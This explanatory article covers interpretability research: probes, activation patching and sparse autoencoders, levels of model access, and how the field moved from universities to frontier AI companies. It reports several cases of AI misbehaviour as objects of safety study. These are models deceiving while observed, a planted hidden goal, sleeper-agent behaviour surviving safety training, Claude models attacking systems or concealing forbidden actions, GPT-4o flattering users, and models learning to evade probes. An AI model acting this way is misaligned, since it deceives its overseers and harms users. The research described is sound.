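# How interpretability research moved from universities into frontier AI companies

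## What interpretability research is and what it needs from a model

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, chiefly by examining their internal workings. Developers design the training process through which a network acquires its abilities, but they do not write its internal mechanisms by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms. Researchers hope that understanding them will let people monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour and predict what they will do in untested situations.

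Researchers in the best-known strand, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the computations inside a network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as translating those computations into algorithms that a person can follow. The term also refers to the community that grew up around this work. An older university strand, NLP interpretability, comes out of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers have studied language models since about 2016.

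Since about 2020, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have led mechanistic interpretability research. These are frontier companies, meaning they train some of the most capable models of their time. Their leading models are mostly closed, so outsiders can use them through a product or a programming interface but cannot obtain the models themselves. How much this hampers outside researchers depends on what their methods require.

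### Inside a language model

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a very long calculation. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one version of Meta's Llama model, "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. In most current models a layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple units called neurons that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

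A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −4. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the neuron computes 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, which many networks then replace with zero under a rule called ReLU that sets negative results to zero.

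### Features, circuits and two ways of testing them

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can recognise. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an image-recognition network that become active when a curve of a particular orientation appears. They checked this interpretation in several ways. Images they generated to excite such a neuron came out as curves, and when they rotated a picture, activity passed from one curve neuron to the next. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

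A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out one step of the computation. In the same network, a car detector uses window features at the top of the region it covers and wheel features at the bottom. Olah and colleagues could read this arrangement from the weights between the neurons.

Many other neurons respond to more than one thing. One in that network is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These "polysemantic" neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. Olah and colleagues saw this with the car feature, which the next layer spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs. This mixing does little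 harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

A researcher can find out whether a model's activations contain some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Suppose she has a thousand film reviews, each labelled as praise or complaint. She runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A pattern that predicts sentiment, they note, may not be the one the model relies on to judge sentiment.

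Activation patching addresses that weakness by changing the activations. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activations carried the information about location. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where that information is at each stage. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

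Patching can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines a refined version in which the researcher transplants only one direction within the activations, and finds that it can produce an illusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the chosen direction may combine a component that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching then changes the answer through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. Researchers can also overlook a pathway that the model does use, because disabling it may not change the answer if a second pathway does the same job.

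### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without one. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, while the weights of the model under study stay fixed. Let h be the list of activations at one layer for one token. In simplified form the SAE computes

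f = ReLU(W_e h + b)

h′ = W_d f

and training adjusts W_e, W_d and b to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, so most features can be switched off. The offsets b help set how strong a signal must be before its feature switches on. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and h′ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of f. In the loss, the squared error penalizes poor reconstruction, and λ times the sum of the entries of f penalizes using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ to set the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy.

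Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly from the first two directions, in amounts 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ. It can also rebuild them exactly from the third direction alone, in the amount 5, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. All three directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and the entries of f smaller.

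In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model. Their version also subtracts a learned offset from h and adds it back to h′. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features. Some of these were far more specific than the neurons, responding, for example, to text in Arabic script. Later designs often change the sparseness rule; one popular variant keeps only the K largest entries of f.

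A readable feature is only limited evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. One author scored a random set of features by hand and rated the trained network's features higher. Automated scoring gave the random network's features the higher median, largely because many of them responded to a single token and were easy to describe. SAEs are also not always the best tool when researchers already know what they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering a Llama model into a chosen language, in which a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and one built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone. The advantage of SAEs is that they can find features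 nobody thought to look for. They need only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses.

### Four levels of access

These methods require the owner of a model to give researchers very different levels of access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the ways of working with a model into five categories: sampling text from it, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background material such as the training data. For interpretability, four levels are enough, and each level in the table includes the ones above it.

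| Level of access | What it adds | What a researcher can run |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | The model's replies | Tests of behaviour only |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Finer tests of behaviour |
| Activations and gradients | The numbers inside the model during a run, and the ability to change them | Probes, activation patching, SAEs, tests of a proposed circuit |
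| Weights, training data and checkpoints | The learned numbers, the text behind them, and copies of the model saved during training | All of these, plus reading circuits from the weights and tracing how they formed |

With text alone, a researcher can do only the first two runs of the patching experiment, which produce "Paris" and "Rome". Output probabilities would let her measure how much the probability of "Rome" falls when she rewords the prompt, but she still couldn't identify which part of the model is responsible.

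The other methods all begin with activations. Probes and SAEs only require reading them, while patching also requires changing them. Gradients measure how much a chosen result would shift if one of the model's numbers changed slightly, and researchers use them to choose which components to test. None of this strictly requires giving researchers the numbers themselves. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can switch off a component without knowing its original value, and can train a probe without seeing the exact activations it works on. Proposals for structured access build on this and would let outsiders run specified kinds of experiment without receiving the weights.

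Reading a circuit directly, as Olah and colleagues did with the car detector, requires the model's weights. Researchers use the term white-box access for the ability to read, and usually to change, activations or weights. Some research also needs the training data. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager of being unable to tell, without it, whether a worrying behaviour came straight from the data or was something the model had generalised on its own. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often withhold this data. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3.1 but not its training data.

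None of the 25 interpretability papers that Bucknall and Trager collected in April 2023 relied on a programming interface alone. Of these papers, 14 studied models that the authors or their organisations had built, 9 studied openly released models and 2 combined several kinds of access. The collection started from the publications of AI companies and safety laboratories, which probably inflates the figure of 14 but does not explain why no paper relied on an interface alone.

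### Three neurons in Llama

A short experiment in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between access to a model's probabilities and access to its activations. The paper uses it to demonstrate NNsight, a programming library for work on model internals. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, continues the prompt "The truth is the" with "truth". The researchers then set the activations of three neurons in the layer 16 MLP (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token of the prompt. The later layers run as usual on the altered activations, and the most probable next token becomes "lie".

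The experiment does not change the weights, so the next run without the edit gives "truth" again. It resembles activation patching, except that the researcher chooses the new value instead of copying it from another run. One prompt is not enough to show that these neurons deal with truth or negation in general. That would take many prompts, along with control runs in which the researcher changes other neurons by the same amount.

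A customer using an ordinary commercial interface could not do even this much. The customer sends text and a few settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the choice of tokens, and receives text, on some services with token probabilities. The company's computers calculate the activations of every layer to produce the reply, but the customer cannot specify a layer or neuron in the request, and the reply contains no activations. The customer could tell the model to end the sentence with "lie", and it would probably do so, but the customer would learn nothing about its neurons. NNsight does not solve this problem because, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Anthropic's own researchers have an internal tool, Garçon, for inspecting and altering large models.

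### Who does the research

The affiliations of Sharkey and colleagues are fairly representative of the kinds of institution that do interpretability research. Company teams, like those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can study their employers' models from the inside. University groups, including those at Northeastern University, MIT and Tel Aviv University, work mostly on open-weight models. Non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI fund their research with grants and donations, and EleutherAI has also trained and released models for others to study. Start-ups such as Goodfire and Leap Laboratories are trying to turn interpretability into a business.

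## How the work came to be done inside AI companies

Mechanistic interpretability largely began in company laboratories, with studies of image-recognition networks at Google and OpenAI. Meanwhile, university researchers were studying how networks handle language, with their own methods and workshops. In 2021 the company researchers, by then at Anthropic, also began studying language models. The two groups were now working on much the same problem but barely knew each other.

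*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells this history from the university side, which includes the authors' own earlier papers. *The Urgency of Interpretability* tells it from the company side. Its author, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic and acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shaped his view. The two accounts agree about where the mechanistic strand came from. But Amodei goes straight from vision models to Anthropic's work on language, so anyone who read only his essay could think that companies invented the whole field.

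### Language networks at the universities, 2016 to 2020

Researchers in natural language processing were interpreting numbers inside language systems before they studied whole networks. In 2013 a method called word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, got many researchers interested in what such lists contain. They could reason by analogy from one word to a related one by adding and subtracting the lists. Critics soon pointed out that the lists depended heavily on how common a word was, and that some of their interesting properties didn't affect how systems that used them behaved.

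By 2016 researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure in whole networks. Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Many of the questions came from linguistics. One was whether the summary still records, after the network has read "the keys to the cabinet", that the subject is plural and the next word should be "are". Probes were an early tool for answering such questions.

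Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it soon dominated the rankings on standard language tasks. The audience for interpretability grew as many people wanted to know how it worked. The design also gave researchers a new part to examine, the attention head. Each layer has several, and a researcher can plot how strongly a head draws on each word. In 2019 several groups reported links between these patterns and grammar. Others looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax or bias.

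The field quickly gained its own venues. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language research. In 2020 the ACL added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main conference. Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience only a few years earlier.

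Researchers had also found many of the weaknesses in their own tools. Some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, which suggested that the probe was learning the task itself rather than revealing what the network had learned. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and some checked their findings by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Activation patching also dates from this period. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, although a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability later credited it to a 2022 paper.

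### Vision models at Google and OpenAI

Chris Olah, the central figure in interpretability research at AI companies, had little to do with universities. According to Economyup's *Chi è Chris Olah, cofondatore di Anthropic con gli Amodei*, he left university at 18 to do research on his own. Two years later he won a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who pursue projects outside higher education. In 2015 he joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and he later moved to OpenAI.

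In those years machine learning mostly meant image recognition. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's answer. A saliency map of a dog photograph might highlight the snout, but it does not show what the network computes from the snout. From about 2016, researchers questioned in a series of papers whether the maps were reliable.

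Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" to set his approach apart from saliency maps, as he has confirmed more than once. The name therefore implied no contrast with the university research on language, which few people in computer vision followed. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) explained the approach by comparing neural networks to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary file that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Training produces weights, which are like the binary file, but there was never any source code. Olah aimed to recover something like that missing source code, with features as the variables and the weights connecting them as the instructions.

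OpenAI researchers set out this programme in the Circuits articles, which ran in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. The series opened with *Zoom In*, the article on curve and car detectors, and two more papers dealt with curve detectors alone. The researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had made public, so a university group could have done the same work. The companies' contribution at this stage seems to have been employing people who wanted to do it.

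The approach also had doubters. Olah recalled in his talk that a longtime colleague had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He suspected that many others agreed.

### Anthropic turns to language

When Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, they made mechanistic interpretability central to the company's direction and applied it to language models. The team published its first work in December 2021 on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. This work included a mathematical framework for analyzing small Transformers, exercises for other researchers and a description of the company's internal tool, Garçon. The team modeled these publications on the OpenAI articles and would have submitted them to *Distill*, but the journal had suspended publication.

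If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again some sentences later, a language model will often predict "Lovelace" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. In an early finding, Anthropic's researchers traced this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the information "comes after Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the later head uses that record to find "Lovelace" and raises its probability. The researchers called the later head an induction head.

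University researchers had been cataloguing individual attention heads with predictable behaviour since 2019. The advance was to explain how two heads work together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say excited people in their own community. Olah also observed that induction heads can form only in models with at least two layers, and that the curve of the model's errors shows a visible bump when they form during training.

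Most neurons in language models were much harder to read than this. Amodei describes the majority as an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts, the result of superposition. Olah found far more superposition in Transformers than in vision models. In 2022 the team built toy networks whose features they knew exactly. When features seldom occurred together, a network could fit five of them into two dimensions. Olah said in early 2023 that the approach's usefulness for safety would depend on solving superposition.

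The team addressed the problem with sparse autoencoders, which it applied to a one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, in 2024. It found over 30 million features in Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million are probably a small fraction of the total.

The team then began to trace how features combine. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas. That feature and one for capitals together activate a feature for Austin. The researchers found such circuits by hand and have described only a small number of the millions that Amodei expects a model to contain.

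### Two communities with one subject

By now both groups were studying attention heads, neurons and directions in the activations of language models, but many people in each group knew little about the other. Until the middle of 2023, people in the mechanistic community posted most of their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or discussed them in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many university researchers did not know this community existed. When its members began to submit papers to academic conferences, some university researchers complained that the mechanistic researchers were rediscovering published work.

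The groups have since drawn closer. The organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine-learning conference in 2024 had organisers from both companies and universities. Many university researchers also began to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this was partly because students and funders were looking for work under that name.

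As a result, "mechanistic interpretability" now has several meanings. In the strict technical sense, it means research that identifies the causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. People also use it for any inspection of a model's internals, for the work of the newer community that formed around Olah's teams, or for interpretability research in general. The claim that companies lead the field is close to true by definition if the term means that community's work, but it needs evidence if the term means any inspection of a model's internals, because university researchers had been doing that for years.

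### Why the companies came to lead

Interpretability groups at universities stayed where they were, but individual researchers joined the companies, some of them from outside academia. Hoagy Cunningham was the first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which was written outside the companies and applied sparse autoencoders to language models at about the same time as Anthropic did. He later went to work at Anthropic. Sharkey and colleagues list Bilal Chughtai at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, but by December 2025 he was writing with Google DeepMind's team. The larger shift was in where the strongest models were and in the research that newcomers wanted to join.

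Google released the weights of BERT, its early Transformer language model, in 2018, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in 2019. But in 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface, and Anthropic later did not release the weights of its Claude models. Researchers now generally had to work for the company that owned a leading model to study its activations, so no university group could have searched Claude 3 Sonnet for features.

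This explains why interpretability research on the strongest models stays inside companies, but it is a weaker explanation of why the work started there. The Circuits articles used a public vision model, and Anthropic's early papers on language relied heavily on toy models that a university could have trained. In 2023, Olah recommended superposition to his audience as a problem that people could study without much computing power.

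A second cause was that Anthropic's founders decided to build interpretability into the company. Amodei justifies this by arguing that developers who can judge a model only by its behaviour cannot rule out that training has made it deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well under observation. They also cannot list the dangerous things the model knows, or find every trick users might use to get it to reveal them. Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would find such problems before release, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

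Amodei also sees a commercial use for interpretability. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, for example, which rules out systems that nobody can explain. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage, and he told rivals who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. He is not a neutral judge of his company's motives, but the steady output of its interpretability team since 2021 supports his claim that the company is committed to the work.

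This commitment made possible an experiment at Anthropic in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and several other teams tried to discover it. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most teams found the goal. He said the fastest team had access to a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The teams also differed in other ways, so this one experiment cannot show how much the autoencoder contributed.

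The third cause was a supply of recruits and money from people who feared that AI might cause a catastrophe. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Student societies at leading universities discussed the subject over free meals. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has been one of the newcomers' main routes into the field.

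Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, "tens of millions of dollars" went into the field after the first successes with sparse autoencoders in 2023. This is a commentator's round figure and may well include company spending.

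Such grants mostly help people outside the big companies, so they do not by themselves explain why company teams lead. But they built a community that followed those teams closely. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder results of October 2023, for instance, prompted about a dozen follow-up papers and projects within a year. This support may not last. Some people who worry about AI risk doubt that interpretability will reduce it, and Saphra and Wiegreffe expect many researchers and some of the money to leave if those doubts become the majority view.

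### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has more than one interpretability team, and they come from different traditions. Nanda's team comes from the tradition Olah started. Nanda entered the field after reading Olah's work on vision models, then worked under Olah at Anthropic.

One of his best-known results came from a very small model he had trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 8 plus 7 makes 3 on a twelve-hour dial. He studied the model's weights and found that it had learned an algorithm based on waves and trigonometry, which in effect treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. The result encouraged him to think that researchers might one day understand a whole language model this way. He has since given up that hope but is still convinced that partial understanding is useful.

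In 2023, DeepMind researchers published a circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a large language model with 70 billion weights. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety.

Part of the work of Nanda's team now concerns monitoring, which has to be cheap. Nanda points out that a monitor that cost as much to run as Gemini, Google's main family of language models, would double the budget. His team therefore tested probes, among other tools, on prompts in which a user tries to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Even when the trick worked, a probe could detect from the model's activations at earlier layers that the request was harmful. Nanda warns against making too much of the high success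 rate, because nobody had yet tried hard to defeat the probes.

Probes are an old technique from outside mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda acknowledges, and he calls himself a convert to them. His change of mind shows how far the two traditions' methods have merged.

Been Kim runs another of DeepMind's interpretability teams. She co-authored one of the 2018 papers that questioned saliency maps, so her interpretability work predates the mechanistic label. She and Lisa Schut led a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The researchers looked for positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, and used them to teach the grandmasters the strategic ideas involved. The players said they had learned something new. Nanda considers this work very different in style from most mechanistic research, and knows of no other case in which researchers have passed superhuman knowledge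 from a network to people.

### OpenAI after the Circuits articles

OpenAI's interpretability work has been less continuous. Olah and several others who had worked on the Circuits articles left for Anthropic. In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its programme included automated interpretability. Both men left in May 2024, Leike for Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In his essay, Amodei credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with "some interpretability efforts" and urges both to put more resources into them, though he was writing about competitors.

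Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the Circuits article *Zoom In* at OpenAI, now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire. According to The Information's article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, his work particularly interested Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when the two companies held talks in 2026.

Those talks followed a summer in which OpenAI's models caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and staff struggled to work out why. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. An OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation that February, or making some other commercial deal, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家,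 *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic already had a small stake in Goodfire from a $1 million investment in 2025.

### The three teams in late 2026

Anthropic's team still publishes on the website it started in 2021. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that the team now prioritizes research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. It has taken on a good deal of investigative work for the company. When a Claude model attacks a real computer system or tries to conceal a forbidden action, the team looks in the model's internals for what led to it.

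The team also works with people from outside through the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe how Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, improved one of the team's tools for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The original tool estimates how small changes in the activations would affect later ones and averages these estimates over many positions in a text, though some positions give very noisy ones. The new version groups the activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and learns how much weight to give it, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. The code is public, and the online demonstration runs on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

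Eight people who work in and around Nanda's team at Google DeepMind signed the December 2025 announcement. Several were already known in the mechanistic interpretability community for their work on sparse autoencoders and circuits.

To supplement its own staff, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations whose researchers will assess its models from inside the company, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main business is interpretability. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor OpenAI's models for unwanted behaviour during training, with access to signals from inside the training process. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's research teams, and Goodfire says it will publish some of them as the work proceeds.

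## Three views on where the research should be done

Companies came to lead interpretability research partly because of choices their founders made, and people who know the field disagree about whether this was good. Some think the core of the work belongs inside the companies that build the leading models. Others think it belongs in universities and independent groups. A third view is that the models can stay in the companies as long as outsiders can experiment on them under fair terms.

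Almost nobody holds only one of these views. Amodei, whose essay makes the best case for company research, also urges academics to take part, and some defenders of university research have designed ways to experiment on company models. They disagree mainly about which part of the work is central and whom to trust with it.

### The case for the companies

Amodei never says outright that companies should do the core work, but his plan depends on things that only a developer has. The plan assumes that time is short. In 2025 he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the powerful models would arrive at least three years before a reliable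 way to check them. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is years earlier than its chief executive's own forecast, so it is better read as a target than as a prediction.

If time is that short, it makes sense to study the models that pose the danger before they are released. Company teams can examine a leading model while it is still in training. Outsiders mostly have to work with open-weight models, and how far their findings apply to closed models is an empirical question.

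The developer can also act on what it finds. Amodei wants companies to scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might order MRIs before and after prescribing a drug to see whether it is working. An outsider who found a tendency to deceive in a finished model could publish a paper about it, but only the developer could retrain the model.

Amodei also advises companies on how to use these scans, and only people who control the training run can follow his advice. He wants interpretability to serve as the test set for a model's good behaviour. A test set is a group of examples that researchers keep out of training and use to check what a model has learned. A model that has already seen the test questions may score well without having learned anything general. Similarly, if a company trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped deceiving,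 or it may now represent deception in a way that the probe misses. Nobody can tell from the probe which happened. Amodei therefore advises companies not to train their production models on interpretability results. He also advises them not to consult the results too often during one training run, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test into the model.

Company teams are also large and well equipped. Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with the resources it has brought to the field and the contributions of its researchers. Anthropic's search of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, found far too many features for people to read through, and the company has used an AI system to work out what such features mean. But Amodei calls interpretability "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers", because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't require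 huge computing resources. He wants many more academics to join, especially neuroscientists, and thinks the work is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community takes part.

He complains, though, that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "cultural resistance" in academia. He mentions reports, which he qualifies with "if true", that the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed to be pretexts.

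With this concession, the company view becomes a division of labour in which companies find and fix problems in the leading models and universities work on the underlying science, much of it on small models. This is more defensible than the claim that companies should do everything, but it concedes much of the research to universities, since many of the field's unsolved problems, including superposition, are problems of basic science.

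The best reply to the company view comes from Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who is sympathetic to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire organised, Potts (2025) wrote that he still could not point to a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users. OpenAI had the weights, the activations and control over training, which is all the access that researchers need according to the company view. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and found its causes through informal analysis. OpenAI then fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Nobody reported that examining a circuit or a set of activations had given early warning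 of the problem or helped to find the fix.

This example is not quite a fair test, because flattery shows in a model's replies and Amodei is mainly worried about faults that a model hides. The experiment in which Anthropic's teams looked for a hidden goal is closer to his concern. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, but colleagues had planted the goal on purpose. Potts was also writing in August 2025, and by December 2026, according to Lindsey, Anthropic's team was examining the internals of models that had attacked real computer systems. This was a practical use of interpretability, though for explaining incidents afterwards rather than preventing them.

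Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend the most on people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave, and would rely on them for the near future. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects tests of behaviour to fail eventually as the stakes rise. This supports doing interpretability research inside companies, but makes it somewhat less urgent. Universities, too, are set up to do long-term research.

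If the company view is right, most of the findings that matter for safety should come from people who can look inside a leading model before its release. Companies should also sometimes change or hold back a model because of what they saw in its activations. It would count against this view if outsiders using open-weight models made the same discoveries about as soon, or if companies with full access still based their decisions only on how models behave. Missing the 2027 goal would be weaker evidence against it, because the problem might just be hard for everyone.

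### The case for universities and independent groups

A company that examines its own product has a stake in the result. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller gives the example of an Anthropic web page about research into "emotion concepts" in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a "Try Claude" button at the top. The researchers had found activation patterns that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation and influence what the model does.

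Moller, an independent writer, argues that bias enters through the choice of what to study, and later through emphasis and tone. Moller accepts that the science may well be sound and does not accuse the company of making anything up. On Moller's account, almost every major result comes with two arguments, first that researchers have found a certain mechanism, and second that the company therefore understands its product and can keep it under control. Evidence for the mechanism does not show that the company has this control, but a reader who accepts the first argument can easily accept the second as well.

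Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents" is another of Moller's examples. Researchers there showed that a hidden behaviour, which appears only in certain contexts, can survive ordinary safety training. Later work produced probes that detect such behaviours. Moller grants that research programmes normally develop this way, but argues that if the worst dangers are invisible from outside, the public has to rely on whoever can look inside, which in practice is the company selling the model. Moller applies the same criticism to Goodfire, which sells a way of understanding a leading model rather than the model itself. The criticism also applies, to a lesser degree, to Moller, who ends the essay by asking readers to subscribe to a new publication that promises coverage free of commercial pressure.

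In their review, Sharkey and colleagues credit industry's contributions but also warn that companies have financial conflicts of interest, may publish selectively and offer limited transparency. They also fear that companies could misuse interpretability in lobbying, for example by telling legislators that they understand their models too well to need further rules. Some of the coauthors work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which makes it hard to dismiss these warnings as academic resentment. However, the review carries a disclaimer about whose views it states, so no single warning can safely be attributed to those employees or their employers.

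Claims about progress in interpretability already have political uses. Amodei argues that the United States should restrict exports of AI chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give interpretability time to mature. He also argues that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models, because the methods are too new to write sensible rules for. Instead, he wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He makes these arguments openly, and his point about premature rules is reasonable. But the case for each policy depends on how quickly interpretability is advancing, and the people best placed to judge its pace work for companies the policies would affect.

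Independent researchers can correct for this only if they can repeat the experiments, which requires the company's help when the model is closed. Researchers also told Bucknall and Trager that they often couldn't form hypotheses or draw conclusions because they lacked information about a model's design or training. Bucknall and Trager ask companies to keep old versions available so that researchers can keep studying the same model.

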